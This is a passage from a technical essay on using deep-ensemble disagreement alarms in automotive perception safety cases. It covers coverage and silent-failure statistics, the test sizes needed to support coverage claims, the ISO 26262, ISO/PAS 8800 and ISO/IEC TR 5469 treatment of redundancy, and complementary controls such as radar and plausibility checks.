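| Rainy night | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 7.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 1.2% |

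If a company later runs the vehicles in rain at night half the time, coverage falls to 38% and silent failures rise to 3.8% of inputs, even though the ensemble and the threshold haven't changed.

The test labels need to come from people who didn't produce the training labels and don't see the ensemble's answer. Suppose the test set contains 50 mobile cranes that the original annotators and every member confidently call trucks. With the correct labels, the ensemble has 350 errors, coverage falls from 60% to 51%, and silent failures rise from 1.2% to 1.7%.

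High coverage takes a surprising number of errors to demonstrate. If the true coverage is $c$ and the test errors are independent, the chance that an alarm catches all $n$ of them is $c^n$. To claim coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence when the alarm misses none, the engineer needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 errors. The table gives the same calculation for the lower limits of the three bands.

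| Coverage claimed | Errors needed if the alarm misses none | Errors needed if it misses one | Labelled inputs needed at a 3% error rate, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 200 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | about 970 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | about 10,000 |

These numbers apply separately to each row and operating condition for which the engineer makes a claim. Finding enough errors also takes more inputs as the ensemble improves. At an error rate of 0.03%, finding 299 errors takes about a million labelled inputs.

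The errors must be independent of one another, and errors in frames from the same video usually aren't. If a camera films one cyclist for three seconds at ten frames per second and the ensemble misses the cyclist in every frame, the test contains 30 wrong answers, but they provide little more information than one would. Counting separate encounters with cyclists would be safer than counting frames.

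A reviewer should also ask for each member's output on every test error. With these data, the reviewer can see whether the silent failures were unanimous or a member disagreed by too little to reach the threshold, and can recalculate coverage at other settings. An average correlation or a beta factor doesn't provide this information.

### An ensemble alarm in a safety argument

Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, used an ensemble alarm to support a safety claim in a simple simulation. They trained several agents to move through a 10-by-10 grid without hitting obstacles. They then added a kind of obstacle the agents had never seen and raised an alarm when the agents chose widely different moves.

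Agents can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If the goal lies diagonally ahead, moving up and moving right are equally good, so some agents choose one and some the other. Eilers and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one and subtracting the disagreement that remained.

| | Undetected danger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4.16% | 0% |
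| Disagreement alarm | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement alarm with correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The basic alarm removed about 91% of the dangerous cases and the corrected one about 94%. If the safety claim requires fewer than 0.3% undetected dangerous cases, only the corrected alarm meets that requirement. Eilers and colleagues suggest repeatedly adding or improving safeguards until the evidence supports the claim.

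The 94% is a good result for one kind of danger in a very small world. The calculation assumes that an agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. The correction also requires someone or something to identify the unfamiliar obstacle and choose a familiar replacement. A real vehicle might not be able to do either. The experiment also doesn't test mistakes that all the agents learned in training.

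Eilers and colleagues recommend listing *defeaters*, which are reasons why a safety argument could be wrong. Their examples include an incomplete description of the operating environment, wrong assumptions about the sensors, and tests that miss rare cases. For a deep ensemble, an engineer would add that the members may have been trained on the same wrong labels. The engineer would then have to show that this is unlikely or that another control covers it.

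### Redundancy in the safety standards

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, engineers may assign a requirement redundantly to several elements and lower the grade each must meet, provided that the elements are "sufficiently independent".

exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes the definition that failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together isn't the product of their separate probabilities. By that definition, the members of practically every ensemble that researchers have measured fail dependently, so five networks trained on the same data are a poor basis for lowering a safety grade.

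The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* remains in force. It requires an analysis of dependent failures and includes a framework for identifying them. The comment period for the second working draft of a new edition closed in March 2026, and HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gave an expected publication date of around the end of 2027 for that edition.

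One purpose of this analysis is to find out whether a common cause could bypass the redundancy. Engineers often use checklists for it. *DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, begins with shared resources such as software libraries, and users can extend the list. For an ensemble, they would need to add training images, annotators, pretrained backbones and cameras. VDA also recommends looking for common causes in the development process and its tools, and shared training labels belong in that category.

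The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function, so it applies to an ensemble alarm. It includes an annex on redundant architectures, but it treats AI technology as too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements and leaves each project to argue that its remaining risk is acceptable.

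More general guidance is available in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers three kinds of architecture, which Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe from a late draft:

- **Back-up.** When a detector finds unsafe conditions, the system switches to a simpler function that doesn't use AI, or simply stops.
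- **Supervision.** A separate function keeps the AI's actions within limits that engineers know to be safe.
- **Redundancy.** Several AI components run together, and the system votes on their outputs or combines them.

In the draft, engineers turn to redundancy when they have neither a safe back-up nor known safe limits.

Egawa and Mariani also list ways to make redundant AI components diverse. Developers can use different teams, labelling rules, training data, formulations of the problem, hardware, sensors, self-checks or kinds of AI. The standard recipe for a deep ensemble uses none of these, so engineers can't cite this guidance to support an ensemble unless they change how its members are built.

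The same report includes an FMEA of the training process, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). That analysis is a sensible place to record wrong labels as a failure with its own detection control, such as a second team that relabels a sample. ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification on the subject, and the comment period for a draft of its examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

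Guidance for aviation is developing separately. Egawa and Mariani name AS6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that use AI, and a working group of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. For nuclear plants, Bao and colleagues' reactor-shutdown analysis shows that redundant copies of the same software may receive little credit.

### Controls outside the ensemble

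A second control is most valuable on the errors that the ensemble's alarm misses, so engineers need to measure its performance on those errors. If a radar overlooks 5% of all objects, applying that rate to the 120 silent failures in the example would leave only six. But if the objects that the networks miss are often small or distant, the radar might overlook 40% of them, leaving 48. Engineers should use the 40% rate in an event tree, a diagram of what happens when each safeguard in turn works or fails, because the radar's branch starts only after the ensemble has failed.

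A different sensor still provides some of the best protection against shared training errors. Radar reflections don't depend on how an annotator labelled a mobile crane. But the same cause can still disrupt both systems, such as heavy rain, dirt on the front of the car, a shared power supply or a wrong clock signal. They are also more likely to share errors if a second network, trained on labels that people drew on the camera images, interprets the radar data.

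Physical plausibility checks need no training labels. If the ensemble places a pedestrian 40 metres away in one frame and 20 metres away a tenth of a second later, the pedestrian would have to be approaching at 200 metres per second, so at least one position is wrong. These checks work well on sudden errors, but they can't detect a pedestrian whom the ensemble misses in every frame, because they have no positions to compare. Burton notes that missed objects can be harder to detect afterwards than false ones, and may be more dangerous. The design for the York taxi partly addresses missed objects by comparing the networks' detections with separate distance measurements.

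A simple back-up system that takes over only when the ensemble's members disagree stays inactive on all 120 silent failures, however reliable it is. An emergency brake that monitors distance continuously doesn't need the ensemble's alarm to activate.

Engineers can also restrict where and how the system operates. Driving more slowly in bad weather gives the car more time to react and makes a collision less severe, so its benefit belongs partly in the severity column. Keeping the vehicle off the road on rainy nights would remove 70 of the 120 silent failures in the example, reducing the rate from 1.2% of all inputs to about 0.6% of those that remain. The restriction works only if the vehicle can detect when it applies. If the same camera and networks must detect the rain, a dirty lens could hide both the pedestrian and the rain. A separate rain sensor or a weather service would avoid that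 dependence, although a forecast can miss a local shower.
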